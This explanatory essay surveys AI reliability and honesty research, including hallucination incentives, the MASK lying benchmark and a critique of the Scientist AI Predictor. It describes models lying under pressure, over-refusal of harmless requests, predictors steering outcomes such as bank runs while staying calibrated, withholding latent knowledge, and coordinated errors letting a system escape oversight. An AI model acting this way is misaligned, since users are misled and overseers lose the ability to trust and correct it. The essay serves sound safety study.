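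*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability before performance. It describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, while the failures of others follow no clear pattern. A passenger can avoid using the car that has trouble in fog on foggy days, but she can't plan around random failures. She might still reasonably prefer a car that fails at random if its failures were rare enough.

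How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be useful, because a programmer reviews its suggestions. The same failure rate could be unacceptable in an agent that changes a company's database without supervision.

### Why models guess

Users are better protected if a model indicates when it can't answer reliably. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

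"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper proves that errors can arise even if every sentence in the collection is true. A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, by checking which ones it assigns high probability. Where telling them apart is hard, the model must therefore make mistakes when it writes, at a rate at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements. Valid birthdays are hard to tell from invalid ones because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

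Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score their models often prevents this. On most benchmarks, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model always scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit.

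Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and take away t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t, so the model should answer only then. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) The penalty is the number of right answers needed to make up for a wrong one, so the rule works like a doctor's threshold for referring a patient.

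Consider two invented models with the same knowledge. On a test of 100 questions, both are confident about 60 and get 57 of those right. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets ten more right:

| | Abstains when unsure | Always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 67 |
| Wrong | 3 | 33 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 57 | 67 |
| Score at a 50% threshold | 54 | 34 |
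| Score at a 75% threshold | 48 | −32 |
| Score at a 90% threshold | 30 | −230 |

The guessing model scores ten points higher on an ordinary leaderboard, although it gives 11 times as many false answers. Anyone who treats accuracy as a safety property should therefore look at how often a model is wrong as well as how often it is right. A developer can raise the usual score by making a model guess more, but users would then see more false answers.

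Kalai and colleagues want to add these thresholds to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. They doubt that separate hallucination tests would help much, because a model that abstained would still score lower on all the other benchmarks. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, so they know these incentives well. They support their case with mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train models under both scoring rules to measure how much false answers would fall.

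The pressure to sound sure comes from human preferences as well as benchmarks. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined a reward model, a program that scores answers during training according to what people are likely to prefer. On average, it scored plain statements at 4.03 and statements that expressed doubt at −1.86. Human raters also disliked expressions of doubt. A company that trains its model to please customers may therefore teach it to hide uncertainty.

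*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes changing the reward used in training. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and it gets a point for being right, minus a penalty based on the Brier score. If the two parts have equal weight, a model that reports its true confidence, p, gets an average reward of p², so it does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely to be right. Obviously wrong answers given with 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but their reward would be zero.

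### Knowing when to abstain

Penalties for wrong answers help only if a model's confidence indicates which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks correctly and its confidence is unrelated to success. If it abstains on the half of its tasks where its confidence is lowest, it will still fail at 30% of the rest. Users will have half as many mistakes to deal with only because the agent attempted half as many tasks.

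Many recent agents are close to this position on some tasks. Rabanser and colleagues simulated abstention on the airline tasks by dropping the ones on which each agent was least confident. For most models, this worked no better than dropping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify their failures. All the agents were severely overconfident on these tasks, even though calibration had improved in the newer Claude models. On GAIA, most models had some ability to identify their failures, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. The agents rated their confidence after finishing each task, so the results do not measure how often they would decline a task before starting it.

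Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, models had become better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. The models' confidence was therefore no more useful to users than before for deciding what to check.

Abstaining can also do harm. Someone who asks a chatbot how much paracetamol is dangerous may be worse off with "I don't know" than with a correct answer. Desai and colleagues found a related problem with refusals on safety grounds. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Pan and colleagues would count abstention as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, which excludes a model that avoids mistakes by declining everything difficult. They also hold that a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning is still a failure, because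 the same reasoning may give a wrong answer next time.

### Accurate beliefs and honest statements

The MASK benchmark tests whether a model will give a false answer even when it has the right one and is confident in it, which can happen. Ren and colleagues designed it partly because they thought many honesty tests actually measured accuracy. Most leading models scored well on those tests but lied substantially under pressure in MASK.

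According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has more than 1,500 examples in six categories. Some examples give the model a reason to deny a widely known fact. Others give it a fact in private instructions and encourage it to tell the user something different, so testers know what the model has been told. The remaining categories involve repeating an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics, continuing a draft that contains false claims, and writing disinformation.

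Neither accuracy nor honesty guarantees the other. Suppose a model wrongly believes that a toy is dangerous, but tells customers it is safe because a seller pressed it to. Its statement is true but dishonest, and a test that only compared statements with the facts would not detect the dishonesty.

The finding that larger models were more accurate but no more honest supports the view that developers should not present accuracy as progress in honesty. It is less clear that larger models are more inclined to deceive, because many of the test prompts encourage the model to say something false, and a more capable model may just be better at following instructions. A company that deploys such a model still has a problem, because its customers will hear the false statement whatever the reason.

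Training a model to be more accurate would not remove dishonesty, and could even make a dishonest model more convincing. For example, a model with an accurate estimate of the poverty rate could give a false figure close enough to the true one that readers are unlikely to check it. Other methods may work better. Ren and colleagues improved honesty by directly adjusting a model's internal activity, a technique called representation engineering.

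## Would an AI trained only to predict accurately be safe?

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system, the Scientist AI Predictor, that would have no reason to make statements it does not believe. Representation engineering, by contrast, tries to correct a model that already makes such statements. A user would give the predictor a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and it would return the probability that the statement is true. They argue that the requirements that make the predictor accurate also make it very unlikely to become dangerous.

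Most of the team works at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he summarised the idea as "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

The team's main worry is implicit agency, or goal-directed behaviour that developers never specified. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, including writing by people who lie, scheme or fear death. Developers then reward the answers that people like, which teaches a model to choose answers for their effect on the reader. Flattery is a mild result, but a more capable system with goals of its own might make false predictions to advance those goals.

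Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle. Earlier researchers, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom in a 2012 paper, looked for ways to contain an oracle that was already superintelligent. Bengio and colleagues want to train an oracle so that it is unlikely to develop any goals.

### How the predictor would work

Developers would begin by labelling every record in the training data as either a fact or something that someone said. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a statement that a particular source made at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society has claimed that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The claim is false, but the society did make it, so the predictor can learn from the record without learning the falsehood.

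Whenever a source makes a claim, the predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before any reports, that a drug causes a rash. A blog is 80% likely to report a rash if the drug causes it and 20% likely if it doesn't. One report raises the probability to 31%. A second, independent report from an equally reliable blog raises it to 64%. But if the second blog copied the first, the probability stays at 31%. A system that tracks only how often people repeat a claim cannot tell these two cases apart.

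These calculations are small examples of a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities someone should hold after combining their starting assumptions with the evidence. The Scientist AI would start with a very wide range of possible explanations of the world, giving simpler ones more weight, and then favour those that best explain the data. Nobody can calculate the exact result for so many statements, so a neural network would learn to approximate it. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer would suggest intermediate statements, much like the steps of a proof. The predictor would estimate how likely each one is and use these estimates in its answer.

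Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Developers would fix the data before training began and score the predictor only on how closely it matched the posterior. They could not choose between versions by how well their forecasts turned out after release. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. The predictor could still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, as it would forecast anything else.

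Separate code, called the scaffold, would decide whether to release an answer. It would use the predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would increase the risk of a harm the designers had specified, compared with giving no answer. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

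### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate the posterior and do not depend on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can therefore be wrong, for instance when it has too little data.

The labels are expected to stop the predictor from treating popular claims as facts. The predictor is also expected to learn about the facts behind the claims, because facts are usually the simplest explanation of what people say. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact explains hospital records, animal test results and warnings in many languages. A model that learned only which people tend to make which claims would need a separate explanation for each of these.

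This works less well when every source shares a mistake, such as when doctors overlook a disease in women. A perfect reasoner that considered this possibility would at least be uncertain, but a program that learned to imitate the doctors' diagnoses would confidently repeat their mistake.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that confident mistakes become rare with enough training. An example is giving a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior gives it less than 90%. They prove that the share of these mistakes shrinks towards zero, but only by assuming that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people ask. The proof is short and relies mostly on this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, the result concerns the limit of unlimited computation, so a developer cannot use it to work out how much computation would be enough.

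### The argument for safety

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly might be safe, but real training would stop before producing one. The safety argument is therefore about the imperfect predictors that arise during training. In this argument, a predictor is dangerous if using it, with the scaffold's checks in place, would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than the designers allow.

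The paper considers harms that would require many wrong answers, such as a system escaping human oversight. For that to happen, a predictor would have to repeatedly report to the scaffold that risky actions were safe. Its mistakes would have to fit together, and it would have to stay accurate enough elsewhere to do well in training. Bengio and colleagues think very few possible predictors make this particular set of mistakes. They also see no reason for training to favour those few, because training never rewards the harm the mistakes would cause.

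To turn this into mathematics, they sort predictors by their loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. Each group, or band, contains predictors with similar losses. This makes the comparison fairer, because a trained predictor resembles other accurate predictors more than it resembles a random one. Their theorem is then

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

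R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 100%, which is no protection. The theorem requires only that C be finite, so its practical value depends on how small R and C are, and nobody can calculate either directly.

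Bengio and colleagues use the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies to illustrate why R might be tiny. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong risk estimates per user, and that 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as a rough illustration and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

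But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. A predictor that failed to recognise the harm in gradual emotional dependence might get most of the 10,000 estimates wrong for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had this flaw, about 1% would be dangerous, no matter how many wrong estimates it took to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring training to give enough weight to questions about safety that a blind spot of this kind would increase the loss. They also acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors had little effect on the loss. How much these errors affect the loss is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by type of harm.

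### What the paper proves and what it assumes

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior treats interchangeable futures alike | Proof from the paper's definitions |
| Confident mistakes become rare | Proof, assuming that the predictor converges to the posterior |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most R × C | Proof, assuming that C is finite |
| R and C are small | Informal arguments |
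| The predictor understands statements as people intend them | Assumption that needs testing |
| The scaffold would be safe if it used the exact posterior | Assumption that needs checking for each use |

The scaffold checks one answer at a time, so many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose it allows any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by no more than 1%. If 1,000 answers each raise the odds by 1%, the odds rise about 21,000-fold, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes a 2% risk. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

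The theorem also leaves out several ways in which even an honest predictor could be involved in harm. It does not cover scattered mistakes due to too little data or computation, which include most of the errors that doctors and lenders worry about, such as a missed melanoma. It also excludes deliberate misuse, deliberately corrupted training data, agents that use the predictor as a component, and interactions between several predictors.

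The theorem also measures risk by the posterior rather than by what would really happen. If nothing in the data suggests that two common medicines are deadly together, neither the predictor nor the scaffold will warn anyone, and the predictor will still count as safe.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasters scored on real outcomes can improve their scores by changing those outcomes. LawZero's example is a footballer who has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup while playing for Brazil. He can make his prediction come true by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

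An AI that only publishes forecasts can face a similar incentive if people react to them. This is a case of performative prediction. Suppose a forecast that a bank has a 50% chance of failing would worry enough customers to make the chance 50%, while a forecast of 95% would start a run on the bank and make the chance 95%. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. For a forecast q that makes itself true,

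expected Brier score = q × (1 − q)

The expected score is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. Because lower scores are better, a system trained on them would learn to publish the 95% forecast, which almost certainly destroys the bank.

A wrong forecast can even score better than an accurate one. Suppose the chance of failure is 20% plus 0.6 times the published forecast. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate, and its expected score is 0.25 (lower is better). If the system publishes 100%, the chance of failure is 80% and the expected score is 0.20. Publishing 0% makes the chance of failure 20% and also gives an expected score of 0.20. Both extreme forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points, but they make the outcome easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the error worsens it.

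Training strengthens whatever behavior earned good scores in the past. That may include causing bank runs, even if the system does not dislike banks or understand what it is doing.

One remedy is to hide some forecasts at random and score the system only on those. This removes the incentive to steer events, because a forecast that nobody reads cannot cause a bank run. The system then does best by estimating the chance that the bank would fail if no forecast were published. If that chance is 10%, it will forecast 10%. But if the forecast is published, customers may react to it, and 10% may no longer be accurate.

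### Predicting the effects of a forecast

Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on fixed data, so it could not be rewarded for causing a bank to fail. The scaffold would then query it separately about how likely the bank is to fail if a forecast of 10%, 50%, or 95% is published. A forecast is consistent if the predictor would give the same probability after accounting for the effect of publishing it. In the bank run example, the scaffold would find that 50% and 95% are both consistent. It could then choose between them using a rule that people had written and checked, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

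It could also publish nothing. If publishing a forecast of 50% would raise the bank's chance of failing from 10% to 50%, a scaffold that counted bank failures as harm would probably withhold the forecast.

A rule for choosing between forecasts is a good answer to the worry that the predictor would learn to cause bank runs to improve its score. The system still isn't neutral, because when predicting a run and predicting no run would both be accurate, accuracy can't settle the choice, and whoever writes the rule partly decides what happens to the bank. The advantage of this design is that people can see the rule and object to it.

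Steering could also return through the way companies choose between systems. Suppose a company trains ten predictors correctly, uses them all for a year, and keeps the one with the best forecasting record. If one of them happened to publish alarming forecasts that caused what they predicted, the company might keep that one. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from selecting predictors this way during training, but customers naturally prefer forecasters with good records. The restriction also limits how developers can use the monitoring that hospitals need after release. They can use it to find errors and can add the results to the ordinary data for a later version, but they cannot keep whichever predictor scored best on outcomes that it influenced.

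The formal definition of consequence-invariance has limits too. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will go up becomes the actual probability. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. The predictor would be perfectly calibrated, so testing its calibration would not reveal the steering.

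A consequence-invariant predictor could not do this. The example looks the same if up and down are swapped, so such a predictor has to treat the two directions as mirror images, and a pull towards 10 from everywhere would break the symmetry. The definition still permits a pull towards zero, because zero stays where it is when the directions are swapped. Bengio and colleagues also apply the requirement to the training process, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

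These cases complicate the claim in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. A predictor that influences the number it predicts can be as accurate as one that doesn't. The design protects against this influence by restricting how developers train the predictor, but a high accuracy score does not show that they followed the restriction.

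### Knowledge that a model does not report

A model may also have information that it doesn't give in its answers. Suppose a model monitors a museum's security cameras and has worked out that a thief stole a painting and placed a photograph of it in front of the camera. Its developers trained it on questions that people had answered by looking at the screen. When a guard asks whether the painting is still there, the model may say "yes", because that is what a person looking at the screen would say.

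A model that reported what was really in the museum would have given the same answers whenever the people were right, so testers might not be able to tell the two models apart. Researchers call the task of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", a term from a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

The Scientist AI is meant to keep "a guard would say the painting is there" separate from "the painting is there", so that a user can ask directly whether the painting is there. The Explainer must also state its reasons, such as "something is blocking the camera", and the predictor gives each reason a probability that affects the final answer. If the stated reasons did not support the conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent and the loss would increase.

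The safety of such an AI depends on it giving words their ordinary meaning. It could learn to treat "the painting is there" as "a careful observer would think the painting is there", which is true in nearly all the same cases. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the ordinary meaning because it explains more of the data, and they suggest testing this with paraphrases, contradictions and pairs of questions about what is true and what people say. Such tests could expose a misunderstanding, but a predictor that consistently misunderstood a word might pass them.

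Bengio and colleagues say they have not fully solved the problem, because a network may hold information it cannot express in words. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie, so people can trust it when it expresses high confidence.

Withholding could still be dangerous when the scaffold relies on the predictor for warnings. Suppose the network contains enough information to recognise that a recipe makes a nerve agent, but still gives it the same one-in-a-million risk as any other recipe. The scaffold will then release it. The authors reply that serious harm would require many such failures in a coordinated pattern, which they expect to be rare. This reply, like the rest of the safety argument, depends on R and C being small.

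### Turning a predictor into an agent

People could easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which of many actions would be most likely to achieve a goal and then carrying out that action. In the same way, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone plays the moves it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues expect people to build agents around the predictor. They want the goals to be written in code that others can inspect, and they want the predictor to check each action for harm. But the theorem doesn't cover the safety of such agents.

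*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises the programme's earlier papers, arguing that the guarantee applies only to a predictor with no scaffolding and that keeping the predictor that way is a matter of governance. A company that could earn more from an agent would have a strong incentive to build one. The 2026 paper states this limit more clearly but does not remove it.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the accurate answer might be to build an AI agent that can find a cure. The scaffold could withhold this answer only if its designers had thought to count building such an agent as a harm. Otherwise, the user might follow the advice and create the kind of system the Scientist AI is supposed to replace.

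The same critic doubts that a passive system would be good at science, because science often requires seeking out information. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold could search databases and run software for the predictor, as long as training never rewarded the predictor for influencing the world through these tools. This would probably be enough for looking up past experiments, but it is less clear that such a system could compete with an agent that learned from experience which experiments to run.

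Predictions about what an agent would write can also be dangerous. People can describe a document and have a language model predict its text, a technique known as conditioning. A medical researcher might ask for a review article about Alzheimer's disease from 2040, hoping that an accurate prediction would include a cure. But the model might predict that AI systems will write most such articles by 2040, and that some of those systems will have harmful goals. An accurate prediction could then contain whatever a harmful AI would write, such as a treatment with a hidden danger. A less capable model would be safer here because it could not predict what such an AI would write.

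The Scientist AI is less exposed to this danger because a user can ask whether a treatment would work rather than what an article would say about it. But Bengio and colleagues claim that the predictor would retain enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word predictions, so someone could use it to imitate a harmful author. The scaffold would then have to detect the danger in the resulting text.

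LawZero says that its training should produce a predictor that is "neither sycophant nor schemer", but also one without moral goals. The predictor could estimate whether an action would break a moral rule without caring whether anyone broke it. LawZero considers this an advantage, since a predictor with moral goals might bias its answers to promote them. However, the people who write the scaffold then have to supply all of the system's moral judgement.

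### Evidence so far

No one appears to have published results from a working Scientist AI Predictor. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and it describes what the data labelling must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. LawZero's *Research*, a list of the organisation's work, includes one experiment, in which existing language models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This result is relevant to whether a model could notice that it was in training, but the experiment did not test the Predictor.

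Canada and Germany are giving LawZero C$300 million, partly for computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate goal as a tool that could be attached to existing models to guard against harmful behaviour. The tool could be useful even if LawZero built it by adapting an existing language model, but the theorem might not apply then, because the paper's predictor does not start from a model that has already learned to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues suggest such adaptations as experiments to test whether their training method improves safety and reasoning.

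They also propose a way to test the safety argument. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. If they found many, R could not be small. If they found none, the result would be harder to interpret. After searching 3,000 randomly chosen predictors and finding none dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 were dangerous, and even that assumes they could recognise a dangerous predictor.
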